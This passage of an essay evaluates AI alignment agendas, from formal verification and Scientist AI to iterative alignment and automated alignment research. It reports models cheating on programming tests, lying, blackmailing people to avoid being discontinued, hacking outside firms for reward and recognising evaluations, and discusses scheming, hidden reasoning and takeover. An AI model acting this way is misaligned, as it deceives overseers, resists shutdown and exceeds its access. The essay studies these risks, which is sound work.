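If the chance of error is one in a million each minute, the server room's guarantee has about a 99.9% chance of holding for a day but only a 59% chance of holding for a year. One remedy is to certify the AI for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless it passes certification again. This gives people a chance to correct the model.

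A capable AI also makes ε harder to estimate. If it wanted to damage the servers, it could hold the room at 29 °C and wait for someone to open the door. The average rate of model errors would then be the wrong number to use, because the AI would be choosing when the model was wrong.

Ammann limits the agenda's range accordingly. It covers AI that may be too dangerous for people to interact with directly, and within that range the proof doesn't require the AI to be weak or honest. The agenda excludes AI that could discover and exploit new physical principles just by reasoning about them. Nobody could be confident that any world model included everything such an AI might do.

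### Criticism of proofs about the physical world

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that no engineered system has a proof of good behaviour in the physical world. Before Perseverance landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a tool called PropCheck to show that bugs would not make its landing software fail, but they had no proof that the rover would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

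Dickson also thought supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI were promising a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the specification can allow some probability of harm, and Ammann pointed out that one can prove that a risk is below 1%. They are right about what the 2024 paper promises, but proving that the risk of a Mars landing is below 1% would still require a sound model of the landing.

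The two sides also disagree about machines that make DNA. Dickson argues that to predict whether a new virus would harm people, researchers would have to simulate a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. Ammann replies that it would be enough to show that none of the virus's proteins could get it into a human cell. This cautious test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the wider defence system it belongs to is beyond current capabilities. Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the 2024 paper, commented that the machine could refuse any sequence that a safety board had not approved.

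Both replies make the proof easier by changing what it proves. With an approved list, the board has to do the difficult biology, and nobody can make a new sequence until the board has approved it. A more ambitious example in the 2024 paper has an AI check whether the risk from any given sequence is below a set limit. Dickson's criticism is much stronger against that version.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, makes a more general objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Ammann answers that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one makes them explicit. Stating the assumptions makes the agenda unusually easy to audit, but doesn't make them more likely to be true.

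In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds called the agenda "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. He complained that advocates discuss closed, well-understood domains when they argue that it is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI in general when they argue that it is important. He also thought that anyone who really had a guarantee would not need a runtime monitor. That objection is unfair, since the guarantee depends on the model, which the monitor checks. The complaint about domains is harder to answer, because Ammann considers the approach suitable for power grids and supply chains but not for chatbots or problems that depend on what particular people do.

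Another commenter asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Ammann's post partly addresses this by requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that solution or withhold it, so it has almost no room to hide a message or manipulate the reader. But requests for advice or a business plan have many acceptable answers, and much of the value of advanced AI probably comes from requests like these.

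### What cheaper proofs change

Software is the easiest place to start. If an AI translates a program into another language, much of the specification is that both versions behave identically. In *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann recalls that formally verified components such as seL4, the core of an operating system, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a helicopter with people aboard. But the work such proofs required used to grow steeply with the system's size, so few people attempted them.

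AI is removing much of the work of producing proofs. Ammann's earlier post reported that success rates on miniF2F, a test of formal mathematics, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year. AI systems have since solved open research problems with proofs that a computer can check. Finding a proof can take an enormous search, but according to Dalrymple and colleagues the checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. A checker is also harder to exploit than a set of software tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

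When an ordinary proof is too hard, AI can search for a "neural certificate". For a power grid run by a neural network, this might be a learned function whose value always falls as the grid settles, which would prove the grid is stable. Checking such a function takes far less work than finding it.

A proof checker establishes only that the conclusion follows from the premises. It would accept the server-room proof even if the door were open and the air were damp. Ammann therefore expects that as proofs become easier to produce, trust in a guarantee will depend more on the specifications and the assumptions around them. AI can also help with specifications and assumptions, by drafting models and finding cases where a specification has surprising consequences. Dickson saw much less evidence of progress on these tasks than on proving theorems. Ammann wants people to keep auditing the models,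 because fully automated modelling would let an AI's mistakes or hidden aims into the premises of the proof.

These developments have already reshaped Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). In 2024 it set out to show that AI could do safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, said in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled its machine-learning track because frontier models were acquiring the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the track's £18 million into open-source tools for modelling and proof. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure such as power grids.

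By May 2026, Ammann, now the director, thought timely international agreement on gatekeepers was less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity. That focus is sensible because models and specifications are most reliable for software, but it makes the programme less of an alignment agenda. A verified firewall limits what human or AI attackers can do, but it doesn't make an AI safe to use. The programme also relies increasingly on frontier AI models, and Ammann lists as an open question whether they will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

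### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, leads research at the non-profit LawZero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced LawZero's main proposal, Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. People could use it for research or as a guardrail that blocks dangerous actions by other AI systems. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues formally that Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, would be safe.

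Software would first rewrite the training data to separate facts from claims. It would enter a measurement as a fact, but turn a sentence from a website into a record that the site made that statement on a certain date. The Predictor then has to account for whether the statement is true when it explains why people say what they do. The aim is to learn from human writing, including lies and expressions of ambition, without learning to imitate it.

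The Predictor then learns to estimate how likely one statement is, given others. Its target is the Bayesian posterior, the probability found by starting with a broad range of theories about the world, favouring simple ones, and giving more weight to those that explain the data. The data are fixed before training, and nothing in training rewards the Predictor for what happens after people read its answers. By contrast, a system rewarded for forecasts that came true could learn to cause a bank run by forecasting one, if the forecast frightened customers into withdrawing their money.

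This is also why more computation should make the Predictor more reliable. Its training objective has a single best solution, the posterior, so better optimisation should bring it closer to an honest answer. With human feedback, harder optimisation can make a model worse because the reward is only a proxy. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the Predictor converges to the posterior, cases where it is confident and the posterior is not become vanishingly rare.

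That proof assumes convergence on the questions people actually ask. The posterior can also be wrong. If the records of a server room never included an open door, even a Predictor with unlimited computation would report only the risk of overheating that those records support, and the true risk could be much higher.

### The Predictor's safety bound

Training could still produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. Bengio and colleagues define a dangerous one as a Predictor that would raise the risk of some chosen harm above a threshold even behind a guardrail, which withholds answers when the Predictor itself estimates that they are too risky. They prove that

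probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

Suppose we draw Predictors at random and group them by their training scores. *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If a disaster requires the Predictor to underestimate harm on 40 separate questions, and a random Predictor has an independent 50% chance of doing so on each, *R* is about one in a trillion. If *C* is a million, the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor is at most about one in a million.

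Bengio and colleagues don't measure either number. They argue that *R* is small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors, and that *C* is small because training doesn't directly favour those errors. But the 40 errors might share a cause, such as a mistaken idea of harm or a hidden goal. The network could then make them all at once, and multiplying the probabilities would greatly understate the risk. They reply that a hidden goal would either show up in the system's written explanations or produce a pattern of errors that training penalises. They concede that some of the network's knowledge might never appear in words.

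The argument also assumes that the Predictor interprets statements as people do. Asked whether the diamond is in the vault, it should estimate whether the diamond is there, not whether a well-informed person would believe it is. Bengio and colleagues expect the Predictor to learn the right meaning because one fact can explain many different reports. ARC's human simulator, which answers with what a person would believe, is a concrete example of how this could fail. Bengio and colleagues treat the assumption as empirical and suggest testing it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions.

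The proof leaves out some of the hardest problems. It doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes caused by too little data or computation, or agents built on top of the Predictor. It also leaves designers to choose which harm the guardrail should prevent. Bengio and colleagues say this choice doesn't have to be perfect, since it affects only the guardrail and the safety analysis, not what the Predictor learns. But a guardrail that checks for the wrong harm could fail to prevent a real one.

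It is also unclear whether the Predictor could compete with ordinary language models. It can't start from an existing language model, and its developers can't use reinforcement learning that rewards real-world outcomes. Bengio and colleagues argue that it could in principle match ordinary language models with the same data and computation, but they have not tested this. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) denies any trade-off between accuracy and safety but leaves open how much data and computation that accuracy would require. In July 2026, LawZero announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources to train and evaluate core components at scale. That work should give the first useful evidence of whether the Predictor can compete.

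Demand for agents may be hard to resist. Hatfield-Dodds points out that anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and carrying out the answer. LawZero is already researching agentic extensions of Scientist AI. These extensions will need their own safety case.

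## Judging agendas that extrapolate from present success

Most alignment work at AI companies comes with no proof. Developers train a model, look for bad behaviour, change the training to remove it, and expect the same routine to work on the next model. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, an annual survey by Arb Research, calls this iterative alignment and roughly estimates that more than 500 full-time staff work on it, mainly in post-training teams.

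Some people who argue from present success never explain why it should continue, so their case rests on hope. Others state the assumption they rely on. The most careful also plan how to notice when that assumption fails. Such a plan needs a warning sign that would appear before serious harm and that the AI could not easily hide, and a response that developers could still carry out.

### The assumptions behind iterative alignment

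Arb Research reconstructs the reasoning behind iterative alignment as a list of assumptions. The left column below paraphrases each assumption, and the right column gives one way it could be false.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Language models don't seem very dangerous and might develop into artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Developers switch to a kind of AI that the methods don't suit |
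| Progress is generally smooth | A model gains a dangerous ability between two rounds of testing |
| The relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment | A model can cause a catastrophe before anyone knows how to align it |
| Training does not produce an inner optimiser with its own goal | The network plans towards something that merely coincided with reward in training |
| Deceiving people without practice is hard | A model hides its aims well on its first attempt |
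| Models learn roughly human concepts | A model's idea of "harm" differs from people's in unfamiliar cases |
| Models do not simulate agents | A model trained to predict text plays a character that pursues goals |
| Noisy data still leave human preferences learnable | Raters' mistakes all point the same way |
| Alignment is a superficial feature that light training can add | Later training removes it just as easily |
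| Training for wanted behaviour also prevents unwanted behaviour | A model does its tasks well and causes harm in ways nobody scored |
| Perhaps, a model's reasoning is partly readable | A model leaves its real reasons out of what it writes |

The survey's reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the companies may have better reasons than these. But in December 2025 the survey found no public alignment agenda from OpenAI, only the personal views of one of its researchers, Boaz Barak. An outsider could not have told which of these assumptions the company was relying on, so its public case for future models was then an unstated hope, even if its staff had worked out more in private.

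Several of the assumptions could fail together. If a capable model had a hidden goal, deceived people well and kept the goal out of its written reasoning, the assumptions in three rows of the table would be false.

### Google DeepMind's bet on continuity

Google DeepMind has stated its bet in much more detail. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) rely on "approximate continuity", meaning that they expect general AI capabilities to rise without large jumps as developers add computing power, data and research effort. If they are right, developers could test their methods on each new model and discover a mistaken assumption before it became disastrous. The methods would only have to handle capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale.

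The agenda therefore covers only AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves new risks from superintelligence for future work.

Approximate continuity relates AI progress to its inputs, such as research effort, rather than to time. If AI systems did ten years' worth of research in one year, capabilities could rise sharply and still count as continuous, because research effort would have risen sharply too. Shah and colleagues recognise that people would then have very little time to react, and they expect AI to take over more of the safety work.

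They can also tolerate some surprising jumps in ability, but no jump can take a model from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably. Jumps must also be rare enough for developers to deal with each one with reasonable effort, and each must be confined to a narrow ability. For example, a model that suddenly became expert at one stage of a cyberattack might still fail at the other stages.

Part of the argument comes from the history of technology. When thousands of people are trying to improve something, progress usually consists of many small advances, and solving one part of a problem leaves the other parts as bottlenecks. Katja Grace and her colleagues searched for exceptions and found several jumps that each equaled more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Grace still concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely.

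Research on language models mostly supports this. Gadre and colleagues, whom Shah and colleagues cite, predicted a model's average error on 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using a twentieth of that model's compute. Owen's predictions for broad benchmarks, over a tenfold increase in compute, were off by up to 20 percentage points, which is a wide margin for a developer deciding which safeguards to have ready.

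Performance on a single task can change much more abruptly, but some of this may come from how researchers measure it. Suppose a model must get 20 steps right to complete a task. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, it completes the task in about 1% of attempts. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 98% it succeeds 67% of the time. A researcher who measured only completed tasks would see a sudden leap, even though accuracy on single steps had improved steadily. Shah and colleagues don't rely heavily on this explanation, because people usually care about whether an AI can complete the task. They also suspect that researchers often find the smoother measure only after the leap has surprised them.

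Their evidence makes a huge, general jump in capability look unlikely. It is less reassuring about alignment, because a small rise in capability can cause a large change in behaviour. Pan and colleagues tested nine flawed rewards, and for four of them results got suddenly worse once the networks passed a certain size. Gradual progress also helps developers only if their tests would reveal the problem. An AI could gradually get better at hiding its aims without its developers noticing, and this would still satisfy approximate continuity.

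DeepMind's agenda is therefore an explicit bet. It has a good plan for noticing jumps in capability, but a weaker one for noticing hidden misalignment. Shah and colleagues partly make up for this weakness with a second line of defence, which is to monitor the AI and restrict its access as one would with an untrustworthy employee.

### A recent test of continuity

Figures OpenAI released in November 2026 seem at first to be evidence against smooth progress. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better.

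In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the loss figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

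The data do not show that capabilities jumped relative to inputs. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, a sharp increase in inputs produced a sharp improvement, as approximate continuity would predict. The explanation fits the timing, but nobody outside the company can check it properly without knowing how much compute and research went into each model.

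Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although later training made the models much more useful. When the loss started falling quickly, two indices of overall capability showed no matching change in trend. METR researchers' tentative explanation, reported by Techkoll, is that models also differ in how well they use longer outputs, so benchmark scores can rise without much change in the loss.

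Other measures do show faster progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, driven by models trained to reason at length. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread opened in 2024, breaks one index down by company. On that index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, and Anthropic's in late 2025. The commenter suspects that both companies got the same one-off gain from reinforcement learning, at different times.

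A doubling of the speed of progress halves the time developers have to test their methods between one level of capability and the next, though it is not the kind of jump that would defeat DeepMind's plan. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the skills needed for AI research are also becoming harder to measure. A plan to notice jumps in capability depends on measuring those skills well.

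### The case for extrapolating

The best argument for iterative alignment is that it gives developers feedback from real models. They can see how a model misbehaves, try a remedy and find out whether it worked. A theorist who waits for a method with no conceivable flaw gets no such feedback, and the method might not be ready in time.

Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved* (2026) makes this case from experience. Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, became worried in early 2025. Reinforcement learning was making models more capable, but some had also picked up bad habits. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most models of that generation were willing to blackmail people to avoid being discontinued. He described his worries in an internal memo, but by January 2026 he thought events had shown it was too pessimistic.

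Anthropic had been tracking the problem with automated audits. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as a shutdown it could prevent by harming people, and tries to make it misbehave. A second AI judges the model's behavior. By this measure, Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved around the same time.

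Anthropic's remedies for blackmail and similar behaviour, which researchers call agentic misalignment, were fairly simple. It added some examples of good behaviour, new prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. The measured rate of such behaviour fell to "essentially 0" with Sonnet 4.5 and was still at that level when Leike wrote.

This is better evidence than good behaviour from a single model would be, because alignment improved while reinforcement learning was expanding, which is when pessimists had expected it to get worse. But the improvement took place over only six months, and Leike calls the audits very imperfect. He also acknowledges that training an equally capable model to be malicious would be just as easy as applying the remedies.

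An extrapolation can have stronger support if it was predicted in advance, for a stated reason, and larger models could have proved it wrong. In early 2023, Hubinger and his co-authors argued that pre-training alone would produce a system that predicts text, not one that pursues goals. Models have since grown much larger, and the prediction has held. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger lowers his estimate of the risk of catastrophe due to goals arising in pre-training from 5–10% to 1–5%.

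Supporters can also point out that the outcome depends on how hard people try. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with enough political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety. Many current methods use few resources and developers have not developed them very far, so their present results may understate what they can do.

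### Rehearsing the problem with weaker supervisors

Researchers can partly test whether supervision will keep working when the AI is more capable than its supervisors. In weak-to-strong generalisation experiments, a weak model takes the place of the human supervisor and labels the training data for a stronger model. Researchers then check whether the stronger model copies the weak model's mistakes or does better.

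They report the result as the performance gap recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model).

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model would score 90% when trained on correct labels but scores 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, the strong model has recovered half the gap.

Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this test in 2023 and found that strong models consistently outperformed their weak supervisors. GPT-4, supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks when the training method encouraged it to trust its own confident answers. Ordinary training on weak labels left strong models well short of their full ability, and the researchers warned that human feedback might scale poorly without further work.

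Iterative alignment badly needs a way to measure success at supervising a more capable system before anyone depends on that system, and the test provides one. In 2026, Leike still listed it among the areas where researchers can measure progress, together with unsupervised elicitation, which tries to draw out a model's knowledge without human labels. But a strong model may ignore a small network's errors more easily than human errors, which are common in its training text. These experiments also measure whether the strong model gives correct answers, and a model that knew the correct answers but had a reason to hide some of them would pose a different problem.

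### What present models have not tested

Hubinger agrees that current models are mostly "pretty well aligned". He remains worried because he thinks developers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems that made alignment look hard.

One such problem is that reinforcement learning can bring out a misaligned persona, a character that the model learned to imitate from its training text. Early in 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from this at 10–15%. Developers have since seen such personas emerge, but they caught them because the models wrote down their bad intentions or misbehaved openly in invented scenarios.

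He expects later personas to be harder to catch. A weak model would imitate a superintelligent AI badly, so training favours simpler characters, including the scheming robots of fiction. As the model becomes more capable, training will increasingly favour personas that make full use of its abilities. A misaligned persona of that kind would be much better at hiding, so developers' success in catching earlier ones would be poor evidence that they could catch it.

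Hubinger's greatest concern, at 20–25% in 2024, was training on long tasks in the real world. Suppose an AI runs a company for a year and earns reward for its profits. Gaining money and influence and avoiding replacement will help it succeed, so training may produce an agent that steadily pursues long-term goals. If its goals differ from the developers', it has a reason to behave well in training so that they don't change those goals. Further training on results would not correct its goals, because its results would already be good. In November 2025 Hubinger thought developers had done little training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

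Leike accepts much of this. He says current alignment work is on "easy mode" because people can still read and understand what models produce. Once they can't, he expects the work to feel like improving a score on a test "that you can't look at and don't fully trust". Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to improve oversight of hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress. His optimism depends on using AI to do the remaining alignment research before people lose the ability to understand what models produce.

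The two researchers therefore disagree less about present models than about how much we can learn from them. Leike's results are good evidence that developers can remove misbehaviour they can see, but much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that people cannot recognise. Each new success in removing visible misbehaviour adds little evidence about the kind people cannot recognise.

Events in 2026 also cast doubt on the visible record of success. In August, *Returning to ARC* began its review of the situation with Christiano's judgement that modern AI systems are not aligned with human intent. He referred to a model that tried to hack into Hugging Face to get reward. A commenter added that AI companies had failed for weeks to notice their models breaking into several outside firms. The commenter's impression, offered without figures, was that such incidents were about equally common across developers'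 models, despite large differences in alignment efforts. If that is right, alignment training deserves less credit for good behaviour than its supporters give it.

Christiano doubts that watching methods fail will suggest how to repair them. In his view, a model could go from hacking a company for reward to trying to take over a government by becoming much more capable, without doing anything conceptually new. If he is right, developers who take an iterative approach have already had the warning they are supposed to wait for.

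### Whether developers would notice a failure

A developer who relies on tests has to assume that a model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. While developing Opus 4.5, Anthropic found signs that the model could recognise evaluations. According to Leike, the company removed a set of training data that caused much of this awareness. The final model was less aware of being tested and less misaligned. His team also used the model's internal activity to estimate the effect of this awareness, and concluded that it explained little of Anthropic's progress.

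That was a sensible check, but newer models make the assumption harder to satisfy. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, a METR research note from November 2026, Girit, Hariharan and Shor used AI investigators to explore 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looked fake or the task looked like a trap. A good score on an alignment test is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been for an earlier model, although this finding does not show that the models behaved better because they could tell the tests apart.

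Developers can also look for warning signs in a model's written reasoning, provided that the model does not control what it reveals there. Another of METR's *Notes*, from April 2026, describes fine-tuning four reasoning models to follow instructions about how they wrote their reasoning. On tasks unlike those in the training data, their average success rate at following such instructions rose from 2.9% to 8.8%. The new rate is still low, which is encouraging, but it is three times the old one after only a small amount of training. A developer who relies on readable reasoning could track this rate for each new model and decide in advance what level would be too high.

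An assumption that developers track in this way is much better than one they only state. Tracking helps less if the model can affect the measurement, and Hubinger hopes interpretability can help. A more capable model will probably be better at acting aligned in a test, but it is less clear that it will be better at not *thinking* about the test. He also recommends building models with hidden flaws to see whether developers' tools can find them. The result would still depend on whether the planted flaws resembled natural ones.

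### Why many methods could fail together

Christiano argues in *Returning to ARC* that using a dozen doubtful alignment methods together is less safe than it may seem, because many current methods depend on the same few facts. He puts most current research into three groups.

Research in the first group tries to shape how models generalise. Researchers study how misalignment arises and adjust training so that models are more likely to behave well outside it. Every method in the group fails if very capable models end up training-gaming no matter how developers set up the details of training.

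Suppose five such methods each have a 30% chance of failing. If the failures were independent, the chance that all five would fail would be about 0.2%. If a single fact about advanced AI determined whether all five worked or all five failed, that chance would be 30%. Real methods probably lie between these extremes, but adding a sixth method of the same kind would do little to reduce the shared risk.

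Research in Christiano's second group tries to prevent malicious behaviour by monitoring and controlling the AI or by removing incentives to take over. He expects these methods to break down when people rely on advice from AI they can't trust and no longer recognise a malicious act even if someone points it out. Nobody knows when that will happen, but many methods could fail at about the same time because they all need a person who can tell a real warning from a false one.

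The third group tries to detect misalignment through better tests or interpretability. Even a perfect detector might leave developers with no way to fix the misalignment it finds. Developers could return to methods from the first two groups, but those might have reached their limits. They could also slow AI development, but that gets harder the longer the delay has to last.

Christiano estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before broadly superhuman AI. This estimate reflects this shared risk, though he does not calculate it from separate figures for the three groups. He also thinks developers may apply adequate methods badly, and he counts this as one of the main arguments against working on projects like ARC's, since improving the use of existing methods might prevent more catastrophes.

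On this estimate, iterative alignment is well worth using, because it has a 70% chance of being good enough in principle. But a 20–30% chance of failure is far too high to accept without a backup plan, and that plan can't simply be to use more methods that depend on the same facts.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Noticing a failure helps only if developers are prepared to act on it, and they may find it hard to stop once a new model is nearly ready. In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. Under the proposal, which Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

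This would make the bet on continued success conditional. A company would not go on to the next level until it had shown it could supervise models at the current one, even if its latest model seemed to behave well. The burden of proof would move from people who suspect a problem to people who want to continue.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in reply but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, he found that large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly increased Anthropic's scores on a capability index while hardly changing the loss. A developer could therefore stay within a loss limit and still build a much more capable model. A second limit based on capability tests would help prevent this, as long as developers could still measure capability well.

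The oversight milestone would be harder to define. If developers could pass it by showing good results on alignment tests, a model that recognised those tests could help them pass. A better milestone would require them to find flaws that an independent team had hidden in a model of similar capability, without knowing what they were or how many there were. Failing would be a reason to stop even if the developers had seen no misbehaviour in the model they wanted to release.

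## Judging plans that pass alignment research on to AI systems

Leike hopes that AI will take over alignment research while people can still understand what models produce. In such a plan, people align one generation of AI well enough for it to do alignment research, and it then works out how to align its successor. Their method has to work only up to the handover, so the plan isn't undermined if that method would fail on a superintelligence. But aligning later generations will depend on methods that nobody has invented yet, and a supporter who calls the whole plan scalable by design needs an argument that covers those methods too.

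### How far the first method has to reach

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It had a fifth of the company's computing power and four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI conceded that existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence, because they rely on human supervision. The team meant to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, which would do much of the remaining work.

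In an online discussion of the announcement, one reader asked whether the team still planned to use debate and amplification, given the problem of obfuscated arguments. Leike replied that there had never been good reason to believe these methods would "scale indefinitely". He didn't expect obfuscated arguments to be a big obstacle for a while in alignment research tasks, which he cared about most. Christiano also doubted that the methods would scale indefinitely without major conceptual progress, but he saw little sign of a practical problem with modestly superhuman systems.

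Carlsmith develops the plan in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for an AI that safely does all the cognitive work of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could build the superintelligence alone could also build the MVP first and then use its fast, plentiful help. The MVP might also make an aligned superintelligence possible for people who could not build one alone.

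This is a good argument for preferring the handover to unaided human work. It doesn't show that the handover will succeed, and Carlsmith accepts that even unlimited research at the level of top experts might not be enough.

### Stating when the handover happens

"Roughly human-level" is too vague for an evaluator to use. An AI might write experimental code better than any person and still be poor at judging which experiments are worth running. The agenda's record should list the research tasks the AI must be able to do before the handover and how well it must do them. It should also state the capability level above which people could no longer contain the AI if it turned out to be misaligned. The plan works only if AI can do the listed tasks well enough before it reaches that level.

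Carlsmith expects such a period, because an AI capable of taking over would probably also be capable of expert alignment research. A commenter on his essay disagreed, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be better at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith granted that this might be true over some range of capability, but he was focusing on a different case. In 2023, Christiano thought people could very plausibly get huge amounts of research out of AI before takeover became a significant risk.

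Another worry in the discussion was that supporters might unintentionally change how much work they assign to the AI, picturing a modest research assistant when they ask whether people can build it safely and a fully independent researcher when they ask how much it will achieve. Carlsmith answered that critics can assume the more demanding version, an AI that pursues long-term plans and no longer needs people to keep its research safe or sound. An evaluator should assume the same when judging other supporters' plans, unless they specify what people will still do.

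### Which research people can check

If people can't tell good alignment research from bad, they can neither train an AI to do it nor rely on the results. Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate it:

| Kind of research | How people can check it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measurement improves | Reducing how often a model cheats on a set of tests |
| Normal science | Experiments, predictions and sometimes formal methods | Working out what a network's internal features do |
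| Conceptual research | Thinking and arguing | Deciding whether a safety case has overlooked a danger |

He is fairly optimistic about the first two kinds. People have a good record of judging experimental science, and companies that want AI to do biology or physics will have to solve similar evaluation problems. The record is much weaker for conceptual research, which resembles philosophy in that disagreements can last for centuries. But he doubts that building an alignment MVP requires major conceptual advances that nobody can test. Automated experimenters could first run huge numbers of studies on debate, interpretability and detecting scheming, and people could then use the improved tools to check conceptual work.

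People can also judge the process that produced the research. A reader who can't check a textbook on string theory may trust it because of who wrote it. The equivalent for an AI would be evidence that it behaves the same way on work people can't check as on work they can. A scheming AI could fake that evidence, so people would have to rule out scheming first.

The weak point in this sequence is deciding what the experiments should measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work* (2026), Owen Cotton-Barratt groups the design of tests and metrics with conceptual research. He warns that optimising the best available metrics could produce a less aligned system than following researchers' best guess about how to train one. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay described a related difficulty. A person can usually confirm an AI's claim that a paper has missed an important idea, but may have no way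 to check its claim that nothing is missing.

### The arithmetic of repeated handovers

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes the plan as a chain in which Agent 0 helps people gather evidence that Agent 1 is not scheming, Agent 1 does the same for Agent 2, and so on up to superintelligence. This resembles a proof by induction, which needs a sound first case and a reason why each case leads to the next. Each agent must be aligned, and people must also be able to assess its research well enough to judge the next agent. If nobody could evaluate an agent's work, the chain would break even if that agent were honest.

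Small risks add up over a long chain. If each of ten handovers independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Each handover would need about a 99% chance of success to bring the overall chance to 90%. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives a similar calculation in *Automating AI Research* (2026). A technique that is 99.9% accurate falls to about 95% after 50 generations and about 61% after 500. He thinks things could go wrong quickly unless a technique has a theoretical basis for staying accurate as systems get smarter.

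Real handovers would not be independent, and a shared cause can make the result much better or much worse:

| Assumption about the ten handovers | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|
| Each has a separate 5% risk of failure | 60% |
| A single fact, 95% likely to be favourable, decides all ten | 95% |
| The risk starts at 5% and halves each time, as aligned AI improves the methods | 90% |
| The risk starts at 5% and rises by two percentage points each time, as AI outgrows its checkers | 22% |
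| The checks used at each handover share a blind spot | 11% |

Suppose each new system has a 40% chance of being misaligned, and developers run three checks and repair any problem they find. Each check misses half of the misaligned systems. If the checks fail independently, one misaligned system in eight gets past all three, which gives the 5% risk in the first row. If all three miss the same half, the risk is 20%, and ten handovers succeed only 11% of the time, as the last row shows.

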